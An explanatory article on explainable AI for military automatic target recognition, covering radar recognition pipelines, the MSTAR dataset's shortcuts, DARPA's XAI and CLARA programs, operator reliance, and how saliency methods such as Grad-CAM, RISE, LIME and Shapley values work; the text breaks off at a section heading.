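# Explainable AI for military target recognition: how it works and whether it helps operators

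## What is automatic target recognition, and why is it hard to explain?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects military objects in sensor data and sorts them into classes such as tank, truck or missile launcher. The sensor can be a camera, radar, sonar or radio receiver. El-Darymli, Gill and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, trace the term to an American night-targeting programme of the early 1980s. When the software only advises and a person decides, engineers call it "aided" target recognition. Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods that give people an account of why a model produced an output.

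Older recognisers compared a radar image with stored reference images, which an analyst could also look at. Many current recognisers are neural networks, which compute their answers using hundreds of thousands or millions of learned numbers, and nobody can read a reason for an answer from those numbers. Explainable AI (XAI) is an attempt to provide reasons that people can understand.

### Who the operator is

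The best-known system in service is the Maven Smart System, a US military platform that combines computer vision with other data to help staff identify targets. US Central Command reportedly used it heavily in the 2026 war against Iran, and information reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). According to the same source, before that war twenty people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026), so the people reading its output are less and less likely to be imagery specialists.

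People disagree about whether any of this improves targeting. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven's AI had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move too fast for people to check.

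*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, illustrates the work. Recognition software labels trucks, crates and "military-aged males" in a drone feed, and an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence against one man before passing the decision on. The story was written by critics of the technology, and the three minutes are not a measurement, but it shows that an explanation has to serve someone who is in a hurry and has several other things to check.

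### One radar image, from sensor to label

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes gathered along a flight path into an image. The clearest example of the steps from image to label is a 1990s system whose builders published the numbers for every stage. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes the software, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built for DARPA, the US defence research agency that two decades later funded a program on AI that users could understand and trust appropriately. The system was meant to let two image analysts and a supervisor produce a target report in five minutes, a job that took seven analysts and a supervisor about thirty.

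Detection comes first. The software passes over the whole image looking for pixels that stand out from their surroundings. An earlier Lincoln Laboratory paper, Novak, Owirka and Netishen's *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (1993), gives the rule. Around each pixel of brightness X the detector takes a ring of 80 cells, with a gap inside the ring so that the target's own echoes do not contaminate it, and computes the ring's mean μ and standard deviation σ. It flags the pixel if

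(X − μ) / σ > K.

With a lower threshold K, the detector catches more vehicles but also flags more things that are not vehicles. In the 1997 system, K was 3.5. Novak and colleagues ran 1,528 images of military vehicles and 30 square kilometres of clutter (ground, trees, buildings and anything else that is not a target) through the system. The detector caught 95% of the vehicles and also flagged 905 things that were not vehicles.

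The software then cuts a small square image, called a chip, around each candidate. The discrimination stage measures simple properties of the candidate, such as diameter, texture and the share of bright pixels, and scores how closely it resembles known targets. This stage threw out 875 of the 905 false alarms and kept about 90% of the vehicles.

In the last stage, classification, the system sharpened each remaining chip and compared it with a library of templates. Each template was an average image of one vehicle type seen from one direction, with 72 directions per type. The smaller the squared difference between chip and template, the higher the confidence for that type. About 80% of the vehicles remained after this stage, along with three false alarms. The other vehicles never reached the analyst, and explaining the system's labels can't help with them because they were never labeled.

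For each candidate, the analyst received a vehicle type, a confidence value, the chip and the best-matching templates. The templates were effectively an explanation, because an analyst who doubted the label "T72" could compare the T72 template with the chip and disagree. Analysts had reason to check, since the classifier was correct on only 70% of test images at the coarse resolution used for this trial.

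### What replaced the templates

A convolutional neural network also classifies the chip, but without a library of pictures. It slides small filters across the chip, which is a grid of numbers. Each filter is a smaller grid, often three by three, of numbers called weights. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the results, so the output is high wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. Each later layer of filters runs over the outputs of the layer before it. The final layer produces one score per class, usually scaled to add up to 100%.

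The network learns its patterns during training, and no person chooses them. A training program starts with random weights, runs labelled images through the network, measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of rounds, the network separates the classes using whatever patterns distinguished them in the training images.

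A trained network is hard to interpret, partly because of its size. In *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning* (2024), Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues trained six networks on radar images of ten military vehicle types. The smallest had about 350,000 weights and was 91% accurate, while the largest had 134 million and was only slightly more accurate, at 94%. The bigger problem is working out what the numbers inside a network represent. A first-layer filter may look like an edge detector, but a number deep in the network depends on thousands of earlier ones and contributes to several classes at once, so no word describes it.

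*An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates an explainable decision with a toy sum: 0.35 × red colour + 0.40 × round shape + 0.25 × small size = apple. A person can dispute this decision because each term has a meaning and each weight shows how much that term counts. An ordinary network also has many weights, but they apply to features that have no names. Wang and colleagues try to make these features meaningful by breaking them into physical reflectors that a radar engineer would recognise, such as a cylinder or a three-sided corner.

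Without such help, the operator gets a list of percentages. Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAHD*, built a classifier with US Army funding that leaves the final decision to commanding officers. It is a graph neural network, which treats pixels as linked points, but it also outputs percentages. It is 99.2% accurate on the standard test. In one error, it labelled a BTR70 troop carrier as a BMP2, a different armoured vehicle, giving 46.41% to the BMP2 and 39.23% to the BTR70. An officer can see from these figures that the call was close, but not whether the two vehicles looked alike from that angle or something else in the image caused the error.

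### Why a radar image is harder to check than a photograph

A camera records roughly what an eye would see, so an operator who doubts the label "truck" can look for wheels. Infrared cameras record heat, and their images take some practice to read, but they still show outlines. Sonar builds its picture from sound echoes, and a mine on the seabed may appear as little more than a bright spot with a dark acoustic shadow behind it. A radio receiver stores I/Q samples, pairs of numbers that record the signal's amplitude and phase over time, so an analyst can look at plots of the signal but not at a picture of the target.

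Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images look like photographs but don't behave like them. Militaries use SAR anyway because it works at night, through cloud and at long range. According to the sensor comparison in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2021), it has by far the longest range, but it costs more, takes up more space and uses more power. Metal reflects radar waves much as a mirror reflects light. A flat plate tilted away from the aircraft reflects the pulse elsewhere and looks dark, while a square corner sends it back and looks bright. In one image from Novak and colleagues' 1997 paper, the striking feature of an M35 truck is a bright point where two walls of the cargo bed meet its floor. Shadows fall away from the radar, wherever the sun is. A grainy noise called speckle covers the whole image, and El-Darymli and colleagues point out that a very small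 change in the vehicle's pose or fittings can change the image a great deal.

Some objects are still recognisable in SAR images. A radar image of a golf course in the 1993 Lincoln Laboratory paper shows individual trees and even the flagpole on a green. Telling one armoured vehicle from another is harder, and takes a well-trained and experienced eye according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026). An operator can judge a photograph by eye, so an explanation serves as a second check. With SAR the explanation may be the only check, and a heat map is of doubtful use if the operator cannot read the image beneath it.

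### MSTAR, the data behind most of the evidence

Most published work on SAR recognition, and therefore on explaining it, uses one dataset. MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) comes from a 1990s programme run by DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and the laboratory's Sensor Data Management System still lists it among its public data. The usual version has ten classes: nine Soviet-designed military vehicles and a bulldozer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, count 14,557 images in it and estimate that more than half of SAR recognition studies still depend on it. MSTAR is probably still used because replacing it is expensive. Each new set of airborne images requires flying a radar on an aircraft, as *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* points out.

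The standard test is easy. Every vehicle is in the centre of its chip, on grass, and most of the public images come from the same location. Networks train on images taken with the radar pointed down at 17° and are tested on images taken at 15°. They now score about 99%, but Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, found that a network still scored 73.3% with the vehicle blanked out.

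Accuracy falls sharply when the test images show a different scene or viewing angle from the training images. Liu and colleagues built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR, with 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene. Its stated total of 194,324 images counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems, according to Shaya. On this dataset, Shaya's network reached 96.8% accuracy on new images from the scenes it had trained on, but 22.8% on new scenes. With a deliberately small training set, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away and 26% when it was 45° away.

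Gaps in the training data also tend to stay hidden. Shaya trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle and withheld that angle for ten other types. With a 45° gap, the network labeled 89.5% of the images of those ten as one of the 30 types it had seen at that angle. The 1997 template system, by contrast, could label a vehicle "unknown", and on its sharpest ordinary images it did so for 438 of 499 pictures of unfamiliar vehicles.

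MSTAR also gives researchers little material for studying what explanations look like when the network is wrong, which is when an operator needs them most. A network with 99% accuracy misclassifies only about thirty of Shaya's 3,203 MSTAR test images.

### The terms, and a way to keep score

Software computes a post hoc explanation after a model has been trained, without changing the model. The 1997 templates were not post hoc, because they were part of the classifier itself. A local explanation covers a single output, such as why the model labelled a particular image chip a T72, while a global explanation covers the model's general behaviour, such as which features it uses to recognise T72s. An operator making a decision needs a local explanation, and someone testing the system before deployment will usually want both kinds.

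Two further terms, faithfulness and plausibility, are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what the model actually computed. One common test, which Bauer and colleagues describe, is to cover the pixels that the explanation marks as important and see whether the model's score changes accordingly. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Suppose a classifier has learned to rely on the grass around a tank. A heat map that highlights the turret would be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful one would highlight the grass, which would look absurd but would warn an operator that the classifier was relying on the background.

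The operator then decides whether to rely on the machine's answer. Appropriate reliance means accepting the answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer. Psychologists call the general tendency to over-rely on machines automation bias, which Kahn and colleagues say also includes failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. Underreliance means rejecting a right answer. Their example of underreliance is the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, and the crew overrode it.

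The table below uses invented numbers. An operator sees 100 images, of which the classifier labels 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. The three figures in each cell are for the label alone, the label with explanation A, and the label with explanation B.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right (80)** | Appropriate reliance: 64 / 68 / 70 | Underreliance: 16 / 12 / 10 |
| **Machine wrong (20)** | Overreliance: 12 / 17 / 6 | Appropriate reliance: 8 / 3 / 14 |

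Explanation A persuades operators to accept 85 labels instead of 76, and they would probably report more trust on a questionnaire. Yet appropriate decisions fall from 72 to 71, because most of the extra labels they accept are wrong. With explanation B, operators accept 76 labels, the same as with no explanation, but make 84 appropriate decisions. If we measured only how often operators agree with the machine, A would rank first and B would appear to have no effect.

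An operator who accepted every label would score 80, which is higher than operators score with the label alone or with explanation A. Human review improves on that score only with explanation B. The score treats all errors as equal, but they seldom are, because rejecting a correct "tank" may mean a second look or a lost opportunity, while accepting "tank" for a bus can kill the passengers.

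## What did DARPA's Explainable AI program try, and what did it learn?

From 2017 to 2021, DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program paid eleven research teams to build AI systems that explained their outputs, and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the program. DARPA had formulated it in 2015 and spent a year surveying researchers before calling for proposals in August 2016. The fullest account is *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective by the program's managers and lead evaluator. They are insiders, but fairly open about what did not work.

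David Gunning, the first program manager, briefed bidders the day after the call came out. In his slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), he expected eight to twelve development teams, each costing $800,000 to $2 million a year. At those rates, eleven teams would cost $35 million to $88 million over four years.

### The user the program had in mind

DARPA's 2016 call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, defines the intended user as someone who depends on an AI system's output and so needs to understand the reasons for it. It gives two examples. One is an intelligence analyst whose software picks out items of interest from large amounts of video and other data. The analyst has to weed out false alarms, notice when the model's accuracy is drifting, and decide which items to report. The other is a test operator learning what a new autonomous vehicle can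 do. The operator gets the explanation in an after-action review and uses it to choose the vehicle's future missions.

The analyst's job is close to that of someone reading Maven's output, but the test problems were less similar to it. In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha list the problems for all eleven teams about a year into the research. The problems include answering questions about photographs, recognising activities in cooking videos, detecting pedestrians, simulated driving and the strategy game StarCraft II. The closest to target recognition is probably xView, a collection of labelled satellite images. No team's list includes radar, sonar or radio signals, so the program's findings apply to most military sensors only by analogy.

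### Three ways to get an explanation

DARPA's call sets out three strategies. The first is to use interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow directly. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases with a series of simple questions, and a Bayesian rule list is an ordered set of if-then rules that a program learns from data. The model itself serves as the explanation, as the template library did in the 1997 radar system. A team led by the University of Texas at Dallas worked on such models.

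With deep explanation, developers keep the neural network but modify it or add to it so that it also gives reasons for its answers. A team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN matched individual units in a network to nameable parts such as wheels and handlebars. When those units respond strongly to a picture, the software can report that the object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. Another option in the call is to train a second network to write a sentence justifying the first network's answer.

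Model induction explains a model without changing it. Software varies the model's input, records how the output changes, and fits a simpler model to the results. Charles River Analytics, a research company, used a related method on a pedestrian detector. Its software looked for concepts that people understand inside the network, added or removed them one at a time, and built a causal model from the results.

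These strategies differ in how faithful their explanations are likely to be. A rule list is faithful because its rules produce the answer. A second network that writes justifications can learn to write convincing ones without any access to the first network's reasons, and DARPA acknowledged in its call that this approach need not identify the original network's features. DARPA also suggested that model induction might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations, which could still be quite unfaithful.

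The program's measures did little to guard against explanations that misdescribe the system. They covered user satisfaction, the user's understanding of the system, task performance, appropriate trust, and the ability to correct errors. The closest measure to a test of faithfulness asked users to predict what the system would do next, since an inaccurate explanation should make those predictions worse.

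### Does an explainable model have to be less accurate?

In its call, DARPA asserted an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Gunning's slides illustrate it with a chart that places deep learning high on accuracy and low on explainability, and decision trees at the opposite corner. The slides label the explainability axis "notional", and the chart has no numbers. The program planned to fund methods across this range so that future developers could choose their own compromise. Giving up accuracy would be hard to accept in target recognition, because a less accurate classifier misses more real targets or mislabels more civilian vehicles, however well it explains its decisions.

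By 2021 Gunning and colleagues had found evidence that explainability can improve accuracy. They suggest this is because training a system to produce explanations gives it extra feedback, which may help it learn better internal features. They add that this may not hold in all cases.

Matt Turek, who took over the program in 2019, used a technique called Guided Zoom as the example in his closing slides. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek credits the technique to the team led by the University of California, Berkeley. *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018) builds on the fact that when a network's first choice is wrong, its second or third is often right. On photographs of dogs, the network's first choice was right 86.9% of the time, but the correct breed was among its top five choices 98.9% of the time.

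Guided Zoom re-examines the leading candidates. For each one, it computes a saliency map, an overlay that scores each part of the image by its importance to that answer, and cuts out a square patch around the highest-scoring point. It then blacks out that spot and repeats the process twice, which gives three patches per candidate. A second network judges the patches. Its training material consists of patches cut in the same way from training images that the first network classified correctly, so it has learned what good evidence for each class usually looks like. The final score for a class c is

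score(c) = 0.4 p(c) + 0.3 e₀(c) + 0.2 e₁(c) + 0.1 e₂(c),

where p(c) is the first network's probability for the class and e₀, e₁ and e₂ are the second network's probabilities for the three patches, strongest evidence first.

Wijeratne and colleagues' classifier mistook a BTR70 for a BMP2, giving 39% to the right answer and 46% to the wrong one. If the second network gave the BMP2 patches 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and the BTR70 patches 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 (these numbers are invented), the BMP2 would score about 0.35 and the BTR70 about 0.60, and the label would change to BTR70.

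Bargal and colleagues tested the method on three sets of photographs whose classes are hard to tell apart. These are the results when it re-examined the top three candidates:

| Photographs | Classes | Network alone | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs | 120 | 86.9% | 88.4% |
| Aircraft | 100 | 87.5% | 89.1% |

The aircraft gain is about fifty more correct answers on roughly 3,000 test images. With a stronger starting network, the gain was half as large, with accuracy rising from 89.9% to 90.7%. Some of the improvement may come simply from running a second large network.

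This is good evidence that software built for explanation can raise accuracy. It is weaker evidence against the trade-off, because the underlying classifier is still an ordinary opaque network and nobody tested whether people understood it any better. The technique checks whether the classifier is looking at the same sort of thing as it did in training. Turek's slide overstates this by describing the technique as confirming that the classifier is looking in the correct locations. If a radar classifier had learned to recognise vehicles partly by the ground around them, as the network in Shaya's blanking test evidently had, its reference patches could also contain that ground, and the technique would then accept a patch of familiar grass.

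### What 12,700 participants showed

The program put more effort into user studies than into any single technique's accuracy, or at least its managers give the studies more weight. Gunning and Aha describe four conditions for the first round, in which people used the new system with explanations, without explanations, and with partial explanations, as well as a conventional system that could not explain anything. Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanations. Comparing the new system with the conventional one shows whether making the system explainable reduced performance. No condition had people work without AI, so this design could not show whether people did better with a machine than alone.

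About 12,700 people took part in experiments over the four years. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 took part unsupervised, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Unsupervised studies are cheap and can be large, but an online worker sorting photographs lacks an imagery analyst's training and responsibility for the result.

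The evaluators also built an explanation scoring system that rated the design of each study. It covered the task, participants, explanations, interface, hypothesis, and data collection and analysis. Gunning and colleagues conclude that such studies are hard to design and that teams combining computer scientists with psychologists or interface specialists did best.

One of Turek's slides lists the program's lessons. Users prefer systems that explain their decisions over systems that only give decisions. Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need the help. They are more useful when the AI is wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting them can make performance worse. The slide gives no effect sizes. It cites only one report, from May 2019, which covers the first round of evaluations, so it is unclear how much the later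 rounds contributed to these lessons.

The finding about preference matters least for targeting, because people can prefer an explanation that misleads them. The other three are more useful, but their implications conflict. Telling two armoured vehicles apart in a radar image is certainly hard enough for help to be welcome, but the same difficulty makes a heat map over that image hard to interpret. Explanations help when the AI is wrong, but the operator doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong, and so has to study the explanations for all of them to benefit from a few.

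Turek also reports that in Berkeley's work on self-driving cars, users' trust rose significantly more when they could give the system advice as written rules than with explanations alone. The more important claim on the slide is that this advice also made the cars safer.

The program also widened its idea of who needs an explanation. The call had concentrated on end users, but Turek's slides add developers, who want fine detail to repair the system, and regulators, who want to know whether the system's pattern of decisions meets the rules. Gunning and colleagues conclude that no single kind of explanation suits everyone, and compare the problem to that of a doctor who must justify a diagnosis to a colleague, a patient and a review board.

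### What the program gave up

The psychology team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, was supposed to turn theories of explanation into a computational model, meaning software that could predict how well a given explanation would work. DARPA wanted to check the model's predictions against the other teams' results every year. Gunning and colleagues write that this proved "a bridge too far", and the team produced descriptive models instead. The main one is a diagram in which an explanation changes the user's mental picture of the system, which affects performance and, eventually, appropriate trust, with a suggested test at each stage. Researchers can use the diagram to decide what to measure, but not to predict whether a particular heat map will help, so developers still have to test explanations on people.

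The program also gave up its plan for a common test. Teams were originally going to spend 18 months on problems they chose themselves and the next 30 on shared problems set by the evaluator, with existing methods tested alongside as a baseline. According to DARPA's call, this was meant to avoid a tailored problem for each project, and Gunning's slides for bidders raise the possibility of an open international competition. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a program update, still listed candidate problems, including visual question answering and vehicle control. The program then dropped the shared problems because, according to the retrospective, exploring many approaches across many subjects seemed more valuable.

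As a result, nobody can rank the eleven teams' methods by how well they scored. If explanations help mainly when the AI is wrong, as the program's lessons suggest, the measured benefit depends on how often it is wrong. For example, an explanation might let users who normally accept every answer catch half of the AI's errors without rejecting any correct answers. That would raise their score by 20 points if the AI is right 60% of the time, but by only 5 points if it is right 90% of the time. A reader who saw these results in two separate studies would think the first study's explanation was four times as good. Differences in task difficulty and participants' skill distort the comparison further. The scoring system cannot correct for any of this, because it rates how well a team designed its study, not how much its explanation helped.

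The decision had reasonable arguments behind it. A method for explaining a game-playing agent is of little use on a set of photographs, and a shared test can mislead a whole field, as MSTAR has in radar recognition. Still, the results from the 12,700 participants would have been far more informative about which explanations to use if the teams had tested a few common problems alongside their own.

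### After 2021

The program left behind the XAITK toolkit, a collection of software and papers, and methods that people still study, such as Bayesian teaching, which chooses the examples that best convey what a model has learned. The idea of a supposed trade-off between performance and explainability also outlasted the program. In May 2022, DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a project page from the Pentagon's operational test office, still presented its goal as a range of options between the two.

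In February 2026, DARPA opened a new program that takes a different approach to explainability. DARPA's *CLARA* (2026) describes research that combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software derives conclusions from explicit logical rules. Possible uses include the "kill web", the network that links sensors, decision-makers and weapons. DARPA (2026) expected work to begin on June 22, 2026.

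In CLARA, the explanation is a proof that a user could trace line by line from a recommendation back to the rules and facts behind it. In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, program manager Grosof (2026) gives the example of a rule against striking a target too close to a school bus. The program's requirements also rule out the old trade-off between verifiability and accuracy, since a system must be fully verifiable and make no more errors than the best existing one.

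A proof of this kind would help an operator see why a system ruled a strike in or out, but it would help less with recognition. In one of Grosof's examples, logical rules work on the outputs of a neural network, and the two train together. If the network in such a system labels the school bus a truck, the conclusion can be wrong even when every later step of the proof is valid. CLARA's researchers hope to build logic into the learning itself, which might expose some of these errors, but the main difficulty is connecting a rule to the pixels of a radar image.

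CLARA's tests also differ from XAI's. Each team proposes its own application, but all teams also work on shared scenarios in two hackathons, which partly restores the common problems that XAI abandoned. CLARA relies much less on user studies. Grosof measures explainability by the structure of the proof, which should be hierarchical and unfold into no more than about ten parts at a time. DARPA told bidders in its *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) that it did not expect research teams to need the ethics review required for experiments on people. The independent evaluators may still run such experiments, but a team can meet the explainability target without showing that anyone made a better decision.

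## How do saliency maps work on camera, radar and sonar images?

Software can compute a saliency map, or heat map, either by tracing the classifier's answer back through the network or by hiding parts of the image and recording how the answer changes. Researchers developed most of these methods on ordinary photographs, and some of their assumptions don't hold for radar and sonar images.

In the formulas below, x is the image, xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, and f(x) is the classifier's score for the class in question, for example 0.95.

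### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient of the score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The simplest saliency map shows the size of this number:

importance of pixel i = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

Software computes the gradients for all pixels at once by backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses to adjust the weights. Backpropagation starts at the score and works back through the layers to the image. The resulting map is quick to compute and as sharp as the image, but usually noisy, as Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *C-RISE*.

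A gradient also measures only how the score responds to very small changes in the image. Suppose the score for "truck" rises from 0 to 0.9 as one corner reflection brightens from black to half its maximum, and then stays level. In an image where the reflection is at full brightness, the gradient is zero, so the map omits the feature that produced the high score.

Integrated gradients avoid this problem. The software starts from a baseline image x′, usually all black, turns it gradually into the real image, and averages the gradients along the way:

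IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). The corner reflection now receives the full 0.9 because the average includes the early part of the path, where the score rises. The pixel scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property Bauer and colleagues list as completeness.

Because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a pixel that is black in the real image gets a score of zero when the baseline is also black, however much the network relies on that pixel. Few photographs depend on pure black areas, but radar and sonar images contain nearly black shadows that carry information about the target's shape.

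### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Engineers call the grid of responses from each filter in a convolutional network a feature map. Feature maps in the deepest layers are small, but they still preserve rough positions. A class activation map (CAM) is a weighted sum of them:

L = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ)

Aₖ is the k-th feature map and wₖ is how much that map counts towards the class. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so only evidence in favour of the class remains. The software then stretches the resulting small grid to the size of the image.

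The original version took the weights from the network's last layer, which works only for networks with a particular design. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted CAM) takes them from gradients, so it works on most convolutional networks without retraining:

wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here y is the class score and Z is the number of cells in the grid. A filter gets a large weight if a stronger response from it would raise the score.

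Class activation maps are coarse. In *Explainability of Deep Networks for SAR Target Recognition via Class Activation Mapping*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024) used VGG16, a network whose last pooling layer outputs a 4 × 4 grid for a 128 × 128 radar image. Each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, and 32 pixels is about the length of a tank in MSTAR images. The overlay looks smooth because the software blends neighbouring cells, but a map this coarse can't separate the turret from the hull and may not clearly separate the tank from the grass beside it.

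Score-CAM weights each feature map without using gradients. It masks the image with the feature map so that only the matching part shows, then sets the map's weight to the rise in the score compared with a blank image. This takes one run of the network for every feature map.

### Occlusion, RISE and LIME

Perturbation methods send altered copies of the image to the classifier and record the scores, so they don't need access to the network's internals. Hu, Tunison and colleagues (2023) chose such methods for *Xaitk-Saliency*, the saliency package in the XAITK toolkit, so it would work with any model. A military tester evaluating a contractor's closed software may have no alternative.

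An invented example shows how the methods differ. An image has two regions, the target T and the background B. The classifier's score is 0.10 with neither region visible, 0.40 with only T visible, 0.60 with only B visible and 0.95 with both visible.

Occlusion hides one region at a time and measures how much the score falls. Hiding T lowers it by 0.35, and hiding B lowers it by 0.55. On a real image, the software slides a small patch across the picture and records the drop at each position.

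This method misses features that can substitute for each other. If T alone, B alone and both together all scored 0.90, hiding either one would change nothing, and the map would show both as unimportant. This may have happened in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, by Belloni, Aouf and colleagues. They rotated MSTAR images so that all the vehicles faced the same way, slid an 11 × 11 black square across them, and recorded how often the network was still right. For several vehicles, including the T72 tank, accuracy fell most when the square covered the turret area. For the ZIL truck, no position of the square lowered accuracy much, possibly because several parts of the image were each enough to identify it.

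RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) hides many parts at once. Each mask begins as a coarse grid of cells that are randomly on or off, which the software then enlarges to the size of the image. A pixel's importance is the average score over the masks that left it visible:

S(λ) ≈ 1/(N × E[M]) × Σᵢ f(x∘Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ)

Here, N is the number of masks, Mᵢ(λ) is 1 if mask i leaves pixel λ visible and 0 if it hides it, E[M] is the average share of the image left visible, and ∘ means multiplying pixel by pixel. If the four combinations of T and B are equally common, T scores (0.40 + 0.95)/2 = 0.675 and B scores (0.60 + 0.95)/2 = 0.775. A third region with no effect would still score 0.51, so only the differences between regions' scores are meaningful.

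LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also hides random combinations, but it then fits a simple equation to the results. The regions are usually superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. As Natarajan and Nambiar (2024) set it out in *Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the software looks for the equation g that minimises

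Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²).

Here z is an altered image and D is its distance from the original, so π gives more weight to small alterations. How quickly that weight fades depends on σ, which the user chooses. Ω penalises complicated equations. If all four versions of the two-region image count equally and there is no penalty, the best fit is

g = 0.0875 + 0.325 × T + 0.525 × B,

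where T and B are 1 when visible and 0 when hidden. For the whole image, the equation gives 0.94, close to the true 0.95. With dozens of superpixels the fit is usually worse, and the map can change with the choice of patches, the value of σ and the random combinations.

### Shapley values

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. When the rule is applied to an image, the regions are the team members and the model's score is the winnings. The software adds the regions one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score.

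In the two-region example there are only two orders. If T comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.40, a gain of 0.30, and B then adds 0.55. If B comes first, it adds 0.50, and T then adds 0.35. The shares are

T: (0.30 + 0.35)/2 = 0.325

B: (0.55 + 0.50)/2 = 0.525

They add up to 0.85, the rise from 0.10 to 0.95. The background contributed more than the target, and an operator could not tell this from a label showing 95% confidence.

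For n regions, the share of region i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

S runs over every set of regions that excludes i, and v is the score with only those regions visible. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i. LIME gave the same shares above because there were only two regions; with more regions, the two methods generally differ. Shapley values also handle features that can replace each other better than occlusion does. When either region alone scores 0.90 and a blank image scores 0.10, each region gets 0.40, whereas occlusion would give it zero.

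The number of combinations doubles with every region, so KernelSHAP estimates the shares from a sample of combinations, using a fit like LIME's with different weights. It still needs fairly large regions. On radar images, Bauer and colleagues found that its square patches covered part of the vehicle and part of the ground next to it, which blurs the distinction between vehicle and ground that an operator would want to see.

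| Method | Access it needs | Runs for one map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Inside of the network | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | Inside of the network | Often about 50 of each |
| Grad-CAM | Inside of the network | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Score-CAM | Feature maps and scores | 1 per feature map (512 in VGG16's last layer) |
| Occlusion | Scores only | 1 per position (about 1,850 for a 128 × 128 image in 3 × 3 blocks) |
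| RISE | Scores only | 1 per mask, typically 500 or more |
| LIME | Scores only | 1 per altered image, often about 1,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | Scores only | 2ⁿ (1,024 for ten regions, over a million for twenty) |
| KernelSHAP | Scores only | 1 per sampled combination |

The number of runs matters much more to an operator waiting for the map than to a tester who can leave the computer running overnight.

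### Camera images

People can usually recognise what a saliency map highlights on a photograph, so they can more easily notice when a classifier relies on the wrong thing. Hu, Tunison and colleagues describe two hypothetical aircraft detectors with similar test scores, one of which has learned to recognise a certain aircraft by its shadow. That detector would fail on a cloudy day, and a saliency map might reveal the problem beforehand.

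The researchers tried this masking method on VisDrone, a set of about 10,000 drone images with ten classes of people and vehicles. Detectors output boxes instead of a single label, so the software checks how well the network still finds the same object in the same place in each masked image. The two detectors had average precision scores of 30.8 and 25.9. Both found the same pedestrians with high confidence, but the maps suggested that one relied on heads and feet and the other on torsos. The researchers judged this by looking at sample images. They say it is an open question whether such differences predict which detector will cope better with new scenes.

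### What a hidden pixel should contain on radar

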